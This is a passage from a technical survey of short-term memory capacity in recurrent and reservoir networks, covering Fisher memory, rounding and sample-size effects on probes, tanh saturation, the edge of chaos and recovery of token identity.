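A new input has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/ε, and dividing J(k) by this gives the relative curve εJ(k). Ganguli and colleagues proved that this curve sums to exactly 1 over all lags if A is normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are perpendicular. Symmetric matrices, orthogonal matrices and the ring are all normal. In the orthogonal case, the result follows from εJ(k) = (1 − α)α^k, which is a geometric series with sum 1. A larger α moves memory from short lags to long ones without changing the total.

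For other matrices the total can be larger, up to a maximum of N. In a chain with connections of 2, the variance due to an input quadruples at every step, whereas noise that enters further along is amplified fewer times. The ratio εJ(k) then settles at 3/4, so the total grows as 3N/4. With connections of 1 the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only as the logarithm of N, and with weaker connections it stays bounded. Ganguli lists the same three cases in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*. Units that saturate cannot keep amplifying for long, and Ganguli and colleagues showed that saturation limits the total to about √N. To reach N, a linear network needs a chain-like structure, possibly hidden, that amplifies the input for about N steps, along with input weights that match it, and random weights are unlikely to provide this.

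At first sight, the total of 1 contradicts White and colleagues. An orthogonal network is normal, so its relative Fisher memory is 1 at every width, yet they found a capacity proportional to N. The explanation lies in how the noise scales. In a wide orthogonal network,

m(k) = J(k) / (1 + J(k))

so an R² of one half requires J(k) = 1. The values of J(k) add up to 1/ε, which means that at most 1/ε lags can reach one half. If ε stays fixed as the network grows, the limit is the same for every N. If ε is proportional to 1/N, as in White and colleagues' growing networks, the limit is proportional to N.

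The scaling that applies to a given model depends partly on its input weights. The formulas above assume C has length 1, so a typical unit in a wider network has a smaller input weight. If input weights instead stay the same size as N grows, C has length about √N, and a fixed amount of noise per unit has the same effect as ε/N in the formulas. Tiňo (2018), in *Asymptotic Fisher Memory of Randomized Linear Symmetric Echo State Networks*, scaled the input weights this way and obtained a total proportional to N for random symmetric networks.

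Tiňo's results also show that the direction of C affects memory when there is noise, although it has no effect on the noise-free memory curve. The total excluding lag 0 was four times larger when C pointed along the dominant eigenvector than when it mixed all eigenvectors equally.

Tiňo and Rodan (2012), in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that under some conditions on the matrices the Fisher curve is also a lower limit for the noise-free memory curve, with MC_k > εJ(k) at every lag k > 0. In a normal network the noise-free curve sums to N and the Fisher curve sums to 1, so the Fisher curve accounts for very little of a large network's noise-free capacity. Qin and Sharpee, in *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, have since extended the Fisher approach to networks of several interacting populations.

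### Numerical precision

Computers round every number they store, and the rounding errors act like a small amount of noise. Even this can destroy much of the capacity, because the directions C, AC, A²C, … along which successive inputs enter the state become more and more alike. Each multiplication by A shrinks the components with small eigenvalues fastest. In a network of two unconnected units with recurrent weights 0.9 and 0.5 and input weights of 1, the input from j steps ago enters along (0.9^j, 0.5^j). By lag 10, the angle between consecutive directions is less than a tenth of a degree.

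In a large random network, each new direction A^j C lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the earlier ones, although the directions do not all approach a single line. A readout for lag j has to cancel the more recent inputs, so it can use only the small component of A^j C that is perpendicular to their directions. If this component has length 10⁻¹², the readout's weight vector must have length at least 10¹².

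Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega computed these components for networks with 100 units and a spectral radius of 0.9. With most kinds of random weights, the lengths shrank faster than exponentially. They were close to the product of the j largest eigenvalue magnitudes. Since the eigenvalues of a large random matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius ρ, this product is about

ρ^j √( N! / (N^j (N − j)!) )

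For these networks it is 3 × 10⁻⁶ at lag 50, where the whole contribution of an input is still about 0.005 of its original size, and 10⁻¹² at lag 75, where the whole contribution is still about 0.0004 of its original size.

Double-precision arithmetic has a relative resolution of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The controllability matrix of a 100-unit random network has a theoretical rank of 100, but the rank computed in double precision was 76 for Gaussian weights, 73 for uniform weights and 69 for sparse Gaussian weights. Orthogonal weights gave the full 100 because the component of column j perpendicular to the earlier columns shrinks only about as fast as 0.9^j. Jaeger's measured capacity of about 120 for 400 units with ordinary random weights fits this pattern.

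Many language models run at lower precision. For the same 100-unit network, the product above drops below the resolution of single precision (about 10⁻⁷) near lag 57. For bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with a resolution of about 0.008, this happens near lag 27. These thresholds are rough because the effect of rounding also depends on where in the computation it happens.

The regression can lose further digits. The usual formula for the readout weights uses XᵀX, which contains squares of the state values. A direction in which the states vary by 10⁻⁹ therefore appears in XᵀX as 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for double precision to resolve next to entries near 1. Solving the least-squares problem directly from X avoids the squaring.

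*Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) tested whether rounding behaves like noise. The simulations had no added noise, but the measured capacity still changed abruptly at a certain input strength. At higher numerical precision, the change occurred at weaker inputs, as expected if rounding caused it.

Ridge regression introduces a similar cut-off. The ridge penalty λ has the same effect on the readout weights as adding independent noise of variance λ/T to each recorded unit, where T is the number of time steps. With λ = 1 and T = 10,000, the fitted readout makes almost no use of directions whose variance is far below 10⁻⁴. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) calls ridge regression essential when data are scarce or the spectral radius is close to 1. But the penalty limits the weights by largely ignoring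 the directions with the least variance, so it cannot raise the measured capacity to N.

### Sample size

Limited data make recovery look better than it is when a researcher fits and scores a readout on the same time steps. The plug-in estimate of the memory curve replaces the covariances in the formula for MC_τ with sample averages. Suppose that the state contains nothing about the input at lag τ. Each of the N uncorrelated directions of the state will still have some correlation with that input by chance, and its square averages about 1/(T − τ). Adding these up gives an upward bias of about

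N / (T − τ)

Ballarin and colleagues derived this result for Gaussian inputs, together with a second term that dies out quickly at long lags.

With N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the estimate is about 0.10 at short lags even if the true value is zero. A probe could therefore appear to explain a tenth of the variance of an input that has left no trace in the state. Summing over the first 2,000 lags accumulates this bias and inflates the estimated total capacity by about 220.

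Using many more time steps than units reduces the upward bias but does not remove it. Ballarin and colleagues simulated 100 orthogonal units over lags up to 500 and still found noticeable overestimates when T was about 100 times N. The formula gives a bias of about 5 on a true total of 100 at T = 10,000, and about 69 at T = 1,000.

Scoring the readout on held-out data, which played no part in the fit, removes this upward bias. Chance correlations in the training data do not recur in new data, so weights fitted to them only add error. For Gaussian data, the mean squared error on new data is roughly

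1 + N / (T − N)

times that of the best possible readout. With 1,000 units and 10,000 training steps, the factor is 1.11. At a lag with nothing to recover, R² is then about −0.11 instead of +0.10, and at a lag where the best possible R² is 0.5, the held-out score is about 0.44. A held-out score therefore tends to understate what an ideal readout could do, but it correctly measures how well the fitted probe works. More training data or a suitable amount of ridge regularization narrows the difference.

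The choice of score also affects how much chance adds to the measured capacity. In *Sparsity in Reservoir Computing Neural Networks*, Gallicchio (2020) fitted readouts for 100-unit tanh networks on 4,000 steps, after a washout of 1,000, and tested them on another 1,000. The score, the squared correlation between prediction and target, cannot be negative, so chance alone adds about 0.001 per lag on the test steps, or at most 0.2 over the study's 200 lags. On the training data, chance would have added about 0.025 per lag, or 5 in total.

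Small samples and ill-conditioning bias the measured capacity in opposite directions, so a total close to N may result from the two errors cancelling. Collecting more data reduces only the sampling error, because the sample covariance matrix approaches the true one as T grows, and the true one is ill-conditioned.

### The dispute over missing capacity

Ballarin and colleagues think the gaps between measured and theoretical capacity are "of an exclusively numerical nature". In their view, the papers that recommend particular linear designs for their memory capacity were in effect comparing how well those designs withstand rounding error.

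To recover the theoretical curve without inverting G, they place many input directions side by side in a matrix, use a singular value decomposition to find N perpendicular unit vectors that span its rows, and read the memory curve from the diagonal of the matrix that projects onto those vectors. The resulting curves each sum to N, but this is not independent evidence of full capacity. The method assumes the full rank that the theorem guarantees, and the diagonal of a projection onto N perpendicular vectors always sums to N.

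White and colleagues had already considered Gaussian networks without noise. They thought it likely that a readout could in principle recover about the last N inputs perfectly if the spectral radius was small enough. But they added that "this capacity is unusable in large systems" because the readout weights would have to be exponentially large.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over whether memory capacity should describe the ideal least-squares problem or what a readout can recover from the state in practice. White and colleagues take the second view, which is the relevant one for probes. A probe is trained on a finite set of states computed in floating-point arithmetic, often with a ridge penalty or something similar. Each of these makes the weakest directions of the state unusable, and no choice of probe weights can recover an input whose trace is smaller than the rounding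 error.

Gallicchio tested 10,000 combinations of input and recurrent sparsity in networks of 100 units. Memory was longest when the input reached only one unit, and the number of recurrent connections mattered much less. Ballarin and colleagues cite this study as an example of a numerical artefact. Their theorem implies that neither kind of sparsity should affect the total capacity of a noise-free linear network if its controllability matrix has full rank, but the theorem does not apply to the tanh units Gallicchio used. Feeding a strong input to every unit pushes them all into the curved part of tanh, which may have caused a real loss of linear memory.

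Ballarin and colleagues' argument still matters when comparing a trained model with an untrained one. If a probe recovers an old input better from the trained model, the untrained state may contain the same input in a direction too weak for the probe to use. In that case, training would have made the input easier to read without adding it to the state. A fair comparison also needs the same numerical precision, ridge penalty and number of probe training examples for both models, because any of these can change the scores.

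## Nonlinear networks and the effect of input scale

Multiplying every input to a network of tanh units by ten can leave a readout able to recover only the current input instead of dozens of earlier ones, though the same change has no effect on recovery from a linear network. The tanh curve is nearly straight around zero and nearly flat beyond about ±2, so the size of the inputs determines which part of the curve the units operate on.

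### How saturation weakens old traces

Suppose one past input had been slightly different. The difference passes through the network step by step, and at each step a unit multiplies it by the slope of tanh at that unit's total input. The slope is 1 at zero, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2. For a single unit with recurrent weight a, Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017), in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*, write the difference after n steps as

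δ_n = aⁿ · f′(s_1) · f′(s_2) ⋯ f′(s_n) · δ_0

where s_k is the unit's total input at step k. In a linear unit every slope is 1, so a readout can undo the shrinkage by dividing by aⁿ. In a tanh unit the slopes depend on all the inputs that arrived in the meantime, so the shrinkage differs from one history to the next. A readout with fixed weights cannot correct for this, and the variation acts like noise.

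Inubushi and Yoshimura conclude that nonlinearity always degrades memory, whatever the readout. Their proof covers only small differences in a network without noise, and it assumes the product of slopes is unrelated to the original difference. Nonlinearity can help when there is noise, and they mention a nonlinear design that corrects errors as it runs and remembers inputs for on the order of N/log N steps.

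### The input-scale theorem

A 2025 theorem by Ballarin and colleagues shows how much the input scale alone can change the total memory capacity. The inputs are coin flips with values +σ and −σ. The activation function is an idealized tanh that returns its argument unchanged between −δ and δ, exactly −1 below −D, and exactly +1 above D. A computer's tanh behaves in much the same way because of rounding. The recurrent weights A and the input weights C are random, the largest singular value of A, ‖A‖, is below 1, and no input weight is zero. Let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest magnitudes among the input weights.

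For small inputs, begin by supposing that the network is linear, and ask how large its state could become. The input from j steps ago contributes a vector of length at most ‖A‖^j √N c_max σ. Summing over all j gives at most √N c_max σ / (1 − ‖A‖). If

σ < δ (1 − ‖A‖) / (√N c_max)

then this total is below δ, and no unit ever leaves the straight part of its curve. The network's states are then identical to those of a linear network, so MC = N with probability one.

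For large inputs, the argument compares the new input with everything the network carries over. Every entry of the state lies between −1 and 1, so the recurrent connections can add at most √N ‖A‖ to a unit's total input. The new input adds at least c_min σ. If

σ > (√N ‖A‖ + D) / c_min

then the new input outweighs the recurrent part in every unit and pushes the unit onto the flat part of its curve. Each unit sits at +1 or −1, depending only on the sign of the current input and of its own input weight, and the network as a whole has just two possible states. Multiplying one unit by σ or −σ recovers the current input exactly, so MC_0 = 1. The state is independent of all earlier inputs, so every other MC_τ is 0 and MC = 1.

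For example, with 100 units, ‖A‖ = 0.9, input weights of ±1, δ = 0.1 and D = 3, the total capacity is 100 when σ is below 0.001 and 1 when σ is above 12. The theorem does not give the capacity for σ between these values.

The large-input case is exact for coin-flip inputs because the sign of each input determines its value. With very large Gaussian inputs, the saturated units would still encode little more than the sign, which accounts for only 64 per cent of the input's variance.

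Ballarin and colleagues simulated 30-unit networks in the range between the two thresholds, with ‖A‖ = 0.95 and three kinds of recurrent matrix: orthogonal, Gaussian and sparse Gaussian. At small input scales, only some of the matrices gave a memory capacity close to the maximum of 30, which they attribute to the numerical problems that also affect linear networks. As the inputs grew, the capacity fell to 1 for all three kinds.

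### What remains of total capacity

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of memory capacity "has no practical value". In theory, all architectures of the same size have a capacity of N when the inputs are small enough and 1 when they are large enough. In between, capacity depends on the input as well as the network, so it cannot be used as a single number to rank architectures. They allow that it may offer some insight into how a given model handles a given input.

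A probing study is such a case, because the initialization of an untrained language model sets the size of its embeddings and input weights, which fixes the input scale. The memory curve at that scale is therefore a definite prediction. The criticism is a good reason to state the scale and report R² for each lag, but it does not make the curve meaningless. *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026), a review of reservoirs built from quantum systems, similarly advises researchers to report capacities under a stated protocol. It lists the input distribution, readout, training length and regularization among the things that affect measured capacity. Kleyko and colleagues instead define memory capacity as the most information the current state can contain, and they estimate it for both linear and nonlinear networks.

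Input scale also matters when comparing a trained model with an untrained one. If training enlarges the embeddings, the units may saturate more, and a probe may recover fewer old tokens even if the recurrent weights have not changed.

### Information processing capacity

A readout can still use the products and powers of past inputs that keep a tanh network's MC below N. Information processing capacity, a measure introduced in 2012, counts them too.

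For any target y that is a function of the input history, with mean zero, define

C[y] = 1 − (smallest mean squared error of a linear readout) / Var(y)

C[y] equals MC_τ when y is the input from τ steps ago. The measure adds up C[y] over a complete set of orthogonal targets. No two of these targets are correlated, and together they can represent any function of the input history with finite variance. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a suitable set consists of Legendre polynomials, such as z and (3z² − 1)/2, and their products across different lags. The degree of a target is the sum of the degrees of its factors. The targets of degree 1 are the past inputs, and their capacities add up to the ordinary MC.

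The argument that bounds MC also applies to the full set of targets, so their total capacity is at most N. Each of the N uncorrelated entries of the state contributes exactly 1 to this total if it depends only on the input history, because the targets can then represent it completely. The total is therefore exactly N for any network, linear or nonlinear, that forgets its starting state, has no noise and has linearly independent units.

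A target such as z_{t−1}·z_{t−2} shows how nonlinear functions take their share from plain memory. Let the inputs be coin flips of ±1, and let a readout see two units of a larger network. If the units contain z_{t−1} and z_{t−2}, the readout recovers both inputs perfectly but explains none of the variance of their product, because the product is uncorrelated with either factor. Now replace the second unit by one that contains

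(z_{t−1} + z_{t−2})² = 2 + 2 z_{t−1} z_{t−2}

The readout recovers z_{t−1} and the product perfectly, but its R² for z_{t−2} is 0. The total is 2 in both cases. The state still contains z_{t−2}, since multiplying the product by z_{t−1} gives it, and a neural-network probe could learn this multiplication.

An ordinary tanh network cannot compute this product if its units have no bias (a constant added to their total input) and its inputs are symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of every input then reverses the sign of every unit but leaves the product unchanged, so no unit is correlated with the product. The same holds for every target of even degree, and Takasu and Aoyagi found only odd degrees in their simulations. With a bias, the network can represent even degrees too. A probe for whether two neighbouring inputs have the same sign could therefore fail on one untrained network and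 succeed on another that differs only in its biases.

### The trade-off between memory and nonlinear computation

The paper that introduced the measure tested it on the logistic map, which has a single variable; an echo state network of 50 tanh units; and a simulated two-dimensional chemical reaction observed at 25 points. Each simulation ran for a million steps and covered targets up to degree 9. With weak inputs, the total capacities of the map and the network each stayed close to the system's number of variables until the parameters reached the point where the system becomes unstable without input, and then dropped quickly. In the echo state network, stronger inputs moved capacity from degree 1 to higher odd degrees. Noise reduced capacity more in this regime, because the state then contained products of signal and noise, which a readout cannot use without knowing the noise.

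Takasu and Aoyagi measured the same quantity in their 1,000-unit networks. In a stable, noise-free network, the total capacity was almost equal to the number of units read out. With few units, nearly all of it was linear memory. As more units were added and linear memory grew more slowly, capacity of higher degrees appeared in order, starting with the lowest. In chaotic or noisy networks, the total fell well short of the number of units read out. A probe that uses only part of a hidden state may therefore miss nonlinear functions of the history that a probe of the whole state would find.

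The trade-off also appears in physical hardware. In *Information Processing Capacity of a Single-Node Reservoir Computer*, Vettelschoss, Röhm and Soriano used one analog electronic element with a delayed feedback loop to imitate a ring of 100 units. Its total capacity exceeded 80 of a possible 100 and included targets of up to degree 7. Driving the circuit strongly helped computation but shortened its memory.

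Inubushi and Yoshimura compared linear and tanh networks of 100 units on the target sin(ν z_{t−τ}), where τ sets how far back the readout must reach and ν sets how nonlinear the target is. For small ν the sine is nearly a straight line, so the task is plain recall. With the recurrent strength and input scale tuned for each network, tanh units did better on strongly nonlinear targets when τ was below about 4, and linear units did better on nearly linear targets when τ was above about 4.

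Networks that mixed linear and tanh units often outperformed networks with only one type. On a standard benchmark that combines memory with products of inputs, the best mixture roughly halved the error of the pure tanh network when the task reached 5 steps back. Mixing made little difference at 10 steps.

### Memory near the onset of chaos

Many researchers have held that a random network works best at the "edge of chaos". In a large network with independent Gaussian recurrent weights of variance g²/N, the spectral radius is about g. Without input, the activity of tanh-like units dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. In the chaotic case, tiny differences between two states grow, so later activity continues to depend on the starting state. Inputs push units towards the flat parts of their activation curves, where differences shrink, so chaos begins at a higher g.

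Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, derived a formula for weak inputs and checked it on networks of 1,000 units with an activation function similar to tanh. For a readout that uses a single unit, the average memory curve is

MC_τ = MC_0 · r^τ, with r = g² / (1 + πV/2)

where V is the variance of a unit's total input. Solving their equations for an input variance of 0.01, at which chaos begins at g² ≈ 1.39, gives the following values:

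| g² | MC_0 | r | Sum over lags 1 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The sum in the last column peaks at a g² slightly above 1, well below the value where chaos begins. At lower g², old inputs fade too fast. At higher g², they fade more slowly, but nonlinear mixtures of inputs, and eventually chaotic activity, make up a growing share of each unit's variance. The formula for this sum was less accurate in simulations with g² well below 1.

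In networks that become chaotic without input, weakening the input does not always increase memory. At g² ≈ 1.3, an input variance of 0.02 gave more memory of earlier inputs than either 0.01 or 0.04. The input-scale theorem does not apply to these networks because it assumes ‖A‖ < 1.

*Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) reports a similar result for continuous-time networks. Memory was best when the network amplified small differences locally but was not yet chaotic.

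Other work questions whether reservoirs perform best at the edge of chaos. *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (2020) describes two reservoirs whose performance fell as they approached instability. In one, the state stopped being a reliable function of the input. The other was poorly matched to its task. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, draws on the same work to reject the idea that the edge is generally optimal. It notes that a reservoir's entropy is highest near the edge, but its predictions are not necessarily most accurate there.

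The number of values a unit can output also matters. Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein (2010), in *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*, built networks of 150 units whose outputs could take 2, 8 or 64 values. A linear classifier had to compute functions such as the product of three or five consecutive coin flips from the recent past. With two-valued units, the onset of chaos predicted the best settings well, and networks with few connections per unit did better. The onset predicted the best settings less accurately when units had more values, and at 64 values the number of connections hardly affected the best score.

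Haruna and Nakajima's formula also assumes that the readout uses only a few units, whereas a probe usually reads all of them. Takasu and Aoyagi found that the capacity of a single readout unit peaks near the edge of chaos. However, the declining benefit of further units depends on the correlations between them, not on the distance to chaos. A spectral radius near 1 therefore does not reliably indicate the best recovery when a probe reads the full hidden state.

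### Network structure

The eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix set the memory curve of a noise-free linear network, so particular wiring patterns might matter in tanh networks too. Milisav, Luppi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs*, using networks of 400 tanh units in eight densely connected modules. In some networks, the modules formed pairs and the pairs formed larger groups, as in the brain. The input entered one module, and ridge regressions on the other modules recovered it at lags 1 to 16. The score was the average R² over those lags on new data.

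Networks with more levels of grouping scored higher at every spectral radius from 0.6 to 1.4. In a random pairing, the network with more levels scored higher at least 61 per cent of the time, and the grouped networks always scored higher than random ones with the same number of connections per unit. All the synthetic networks did best at a spectral radius of 1.0, while a network wired like the human brain did best at 0.8.

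Much of the effect probably arises because all the weights in these networks were positive. A random matrix with only positive entries has one eigenvalue far larger than the rest. At the size and density used here, the others would have less than a fifth of its magnitude, so after rescaling to a spectral radius of 1, most patterns of activity fade almost immediately. Grouping adds several more large eigenvalues. Milisav and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater number of closed loops in the grouped networks. The two explanations are closely related, because closed loops contribute to the sums of powers of the eigenvalues.

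When weights throughout the network could be positive or negative, the advantage of grouping disappeared, and some networks reached nearly perfect scores at high spectral radii. Language models are also usually initialized with weights of both signs.

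## Word-like inputs and the recovery of token identity

In a network whose hidden state and embeddings both have 500 entries, a linear readout may explain only 5 per cent of the variance of the embedding from two steps ago and still pick the right token out of 1,000 more than nine times in ten. The right token only has to score higher than the other candidates, which doesn't require recovering all 500 numbers in its embedding accurately. Because a language model takes tokens as input, a probe can identify earlier words much further back than the memory curve suggests.

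### The capacity limit for vector inputs

Let the input z_t be a vector of d numbers instead of a single number. The input matrix C then has d columns, c_1 to c_d, one for each component of the input. Suppose that every component has variance 1 and that different components, and inputs at different times, are uncorrelated. Component i from τ steps ago enters the current state along A^τ c_i, and the best linear readout recovers it with

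R² = c_iᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ G⁻¹ A^τ c_i, where G = Σ_j A^j C Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^j

The trace argument for scalar inputs needs only one more sum. Adding up the components at lag τ gives

tr( G⁻¹ A^τ C Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ )

and adding up the lags gives tr(G⁻¹G) = N. The total is still N, but all d components now have to share it. The earlier argument for nonlinear networks carries over too, so they cannot exceed N either.

Recovering one embedding perfectly uses d of the total capacity, so a state with N = d holds one embedding's worth of recoverable variance. That could be all of the current embedding or half the variance of each of the last two. A 500-unit network that can recover 500 past numbers can recover only five past embeddings with 100 entries each, or one with 500.

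If the components of the embeddings are correlated, the same limit applies after a change of coordinates that makes them uncorrelated. If the embeddings vary in only r directions, recovering one perfectly uses r of the total capacity instead of d.

### Identifying a token

This example is a new calculation, not a published result. Let the recurrent matrix be A = 0.5·O, where O is a random orthogonal matrix, so each step rotates the state and halves it. Let N = d = 500 and let C be the identity matrix, which adds each embedding directly to the state. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 500 random entries of +1 or −1. Each token in the long input sequence is an independent, uniform draw from the vocabulary.

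With these choices G is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times the identity matrix, so R² at lag τ is 0.75 × 0.25^τ for every component. (A finite vocabulary makes the components only approximately uncorrelated, which changes these values slightly.)

To identify the token from τ steps ago, rotate the embedding e_v of each candidate v by τ steps and take its inner product with the state:

score of v = (O^τ e_v)ᵀ x_t

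This is a linear readout with one weight vector per token. The right token contributed 0.5^τ O^τ e_v to the state, so its score averages 0.5^τ × 500. A wrong token's score averages zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the state, √(500 × 4/3) or about 26. The right token therefore stands

s = 0.5^τ √(500 × 0.75)

standard deviations above a random candidate.

| Lag | R² for the embedding | Lead of the right token (standard deviations) | Accuracy among 1,000 tokens |
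|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 19.4 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 9.7 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 3% |

The accuracies come from a formula explained below, and chance accuracy is 0.1 per cent. At lag 2, each entry of the embedding leaves only a faint trace, but the score adds up 500 of these traces, which reinforce one another for the right token and mostly cancel for the wrong ones.

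Counting bits gives roughly the same cut-off. Identifying one token out of 1,000 takes 10 bits. If the inputs were Gaussian, a component recovered with a given R² would supply −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, and the 500 components together would supply about 17 bits at lag 2 and about 4 at lag 3.

The two scores differ more when the spectral radius is larger. With A = 0.9·O, R² is only 0.19 even for the current token and falls to 0.05 at lag 6, but accuracy stays above 93 per cent through that lag.

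These assumptions only partly fit an untrained language model. Its embeddings are unrelated random vectors, as assumed, whereas training tends to give similar words similar embeddings, which are harder to tell apart. But its recurrent matrix is often not orthogonal, and its units are not linear. The readout above also uses the exact weights O and e_v, while a probe has to learn its 500,000 weights from examples. Words in a text are also neither equally frequent nor independent.

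### Perceptron theory

The accuracies in the table come from the theory that Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) presented in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*. They studied networks that receive one symbol per step from an alphabet of size D. Each symbol has a random code vector of N entries, and the recurrent matrix is orthogonal, possibly with a decay. The readout scores every symbol against the state, as in the example, and picks the one with the highest score. The theory is called perceptron theory because this kind of one-layer classifier is a perceptron.

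Each score is a sum of many small random terms, so in a large network it is close to Gaussian. After rescaling, the wrong symbols' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right symbol's score has mean s and about the same standard deviation. The probability that the right symbol wins is

p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh

In this formula, h is the random part of the right symbol's score and φ(h) is the standard normal density. Φ(h + s) is the probability that one wrong symbol scores below h + s, and the exponent is there because all D − 1 wrong symbols must score lower. At s = 0 the formula gives 1/D, which is chance.

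The network's properties enter only through s, which Frady and colleagues call the sensitivity. For a network that starts from zero, has no decay and has received T symbols,

s = √(N/T)

at every lag. For a network with spectral radius ρ below 1 that has been running for a long time,

s = ρ^τ √(N(1 − ρ²))

Setting ρ = 0.5 and N = 500 gives the expression in the example. For long sequences, the type of random code vector makes no difference, and setting many of its entries to zero does no harm until some vectors become entirely zero.

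The number of units needed grows slowly with vocabulary size, because the highest of many random scores rises very slowly as more scores are added. For 99 per cent accuracy, s² must be about 23 with 27 symbols, 36 with 1,000 and 51 with 50,000. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 symbols therefore requires only about 40 per cent more units.

Frady and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of sequences of letters and spaces (D = 27), for several network sizes and several kinds of code vector and recurrent matrix, including random orthogonal ones. The predicted and measured accuracies agreed closely in all these cases. They also agreed when the researchers added Gaussian noise or flipped some of the state's entries at random, and in networks with decay that had received far more symbols than they had units.

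According to the formula, 1,000 units without decay can hold a sequence of about 44 letters at 99 per cent accuracy. This is close to the limit for exact linear recovery of the input vectors, which is about 38 letters. Each letter is input as a one-hot vector, with one of 27 entries set to 1 and the rest to 0. These vectors vary in 26 directions, so the limit is 1,000 divided by 26. Exact recovery requires a regression readout that cancels the interference between symbols. Frady and colleagues found that regression improves on the simple readout mainly when T × D is no larger than about N.

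Longer sequences lower the accuracy for each symbol but can raise the total recoverable information. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, the total peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per unit, when many answers are already wrong. With large alphabets, the peak exceeds 0.5 bits per unit. The example network with ρ = 0.5 reaches only about 0.06 bits per unit because it loses each token long before its capacity is full.

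### Fitted readouts and tanh units

Kleyko and colleagues extended the theory to thirty combinations of network and readout. These combine five versions of the state equation, ranging from linear units to tanh units that keep part of their previous value, with two types of recurrent matrix and three types of readout. In the general formula, the scores of all the symbols are jointly Gaussian, with arbitrary means and covariances. The formula above is the special case in which the scores are independent and those of the wrong symbols all have the same distribution.

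The general formula needs the means and covariances. For seven of the thirty combinations, all with a fixed readout like the one in the example, these follow from the network's settings alone. For a readout fitted by regression, the researchers had to measure them on the network's states. The theory can therefore explain a fitted probe's accuracy from the statistics of its scores, but it cannot yet predict that accuracy from the initialization scheme. With measured statistics, the predictions for regression readouts of 256 tanh units and four symbols were close to the simulations. In the setting where the units kept least of their previous value, recall was nearly perfect up to a lag of about 40.

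The simpler formula overestimated the accuracy of regression readouts in a test with two symbols because it ignores correlations between the fitted weight vectors, which tend to point in opposite directions when there are only two. These correlations usually weaken as the alphabet grows, so the simpler formula should be more accurate for a vocabulary of thousands.

Lack of training data is a bigger problem for large vocabularies. With 256 units and 128 symbols, a regression readout fitted on 65,536 sequences was still less accurate than the fixed readout, which needs no training. A probe that has to distinguish thousands of words may therefore fail to recover tokens that the state contains, because it was trained on too few examples of each.

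For tanh units, the predictions agree with the earlier findings on input scale. Stronger inputs shortened the span over which symbols could be recovered. In a 256-unit network with two input symbols, total information was highest with the weakest inputs and a spectral radius of 1. With stronger inputs, it was highest at a spectral radius somewhat above 1.

### Recovering more inputs than units

A network can hold sequences longer than N if most of their steps are empty. Empty steps add no interference, so when only a fraction q of the steps contain a symbol, the sensitivity of a network without decay is √(N/(qT)). By this formula, 1,000 units could hold 44 letters scattered over 4,400 steps. The readout then also needs a threshold to decide whether a step was empty. Frady and colleagues warn that the formula overestimates sensitivity for extremely long sequences, where the rotated code vectors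 are no longer independent.

Charles, Yin and Rozell (2016), in *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks*, proved a stronger result with methods from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. It extends earlier work on a single input stream, including *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property* (2013). Suppose that a linear network receives d numbers at each of T steps, and that only K of the dT numbers are nonzero. The recurrent matrix is orthogonal with random eigenvalues on the unit circle, so nothing fades, and the input weights are Gaussian. If N is at least

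constant × K × log⁵(dT)

then, with high probability, the network maps different inputs of this kind to clearly different states. More precisely, the distance between two states is nearly proportional to the distance between the two inputs. The required number of units grows with the number of nonzero entries and only slowly with the length of the sequence.

The logarithmic factor is too large for the theorem to give a useful size for a real network. With 40 inputs and 100 steps, log⁵(4,000) is about 39,000. But in simulations with inputs of that size, Charles and colleagues accurately recovered sparse sequences from random orthogonal networks with far fewer than 4,000 units, even with a little noise.

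The recovery method does much more work than a linear readout. Among all input sequences consistent with the observed state, up to the noise level, it searches for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours sequences with many zeros. The search requires

- the exact recurrent and input weights, in order to compute which state a proposed sequence would produce
- a coordinate system in which the inputs are sparse, and an estimate of the noise
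- a new optimization for every state, whose result is a nonlinear function of the state.

A linear probe computes the same weighted sums for every state, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Someone with the model's weights could run the search, but the search would use far more information than a probe does.

The type of sparsity also matters. The method had an error of about 100 per cent on inputs made of a few smooth waves whenever the network had fewer units than there were input values. This happens because each eigenvalue on the unit circle makes the network respond to one frequency of the input. If the input contains only a few frequencies, most of the network's measurements contain almost no information about it.

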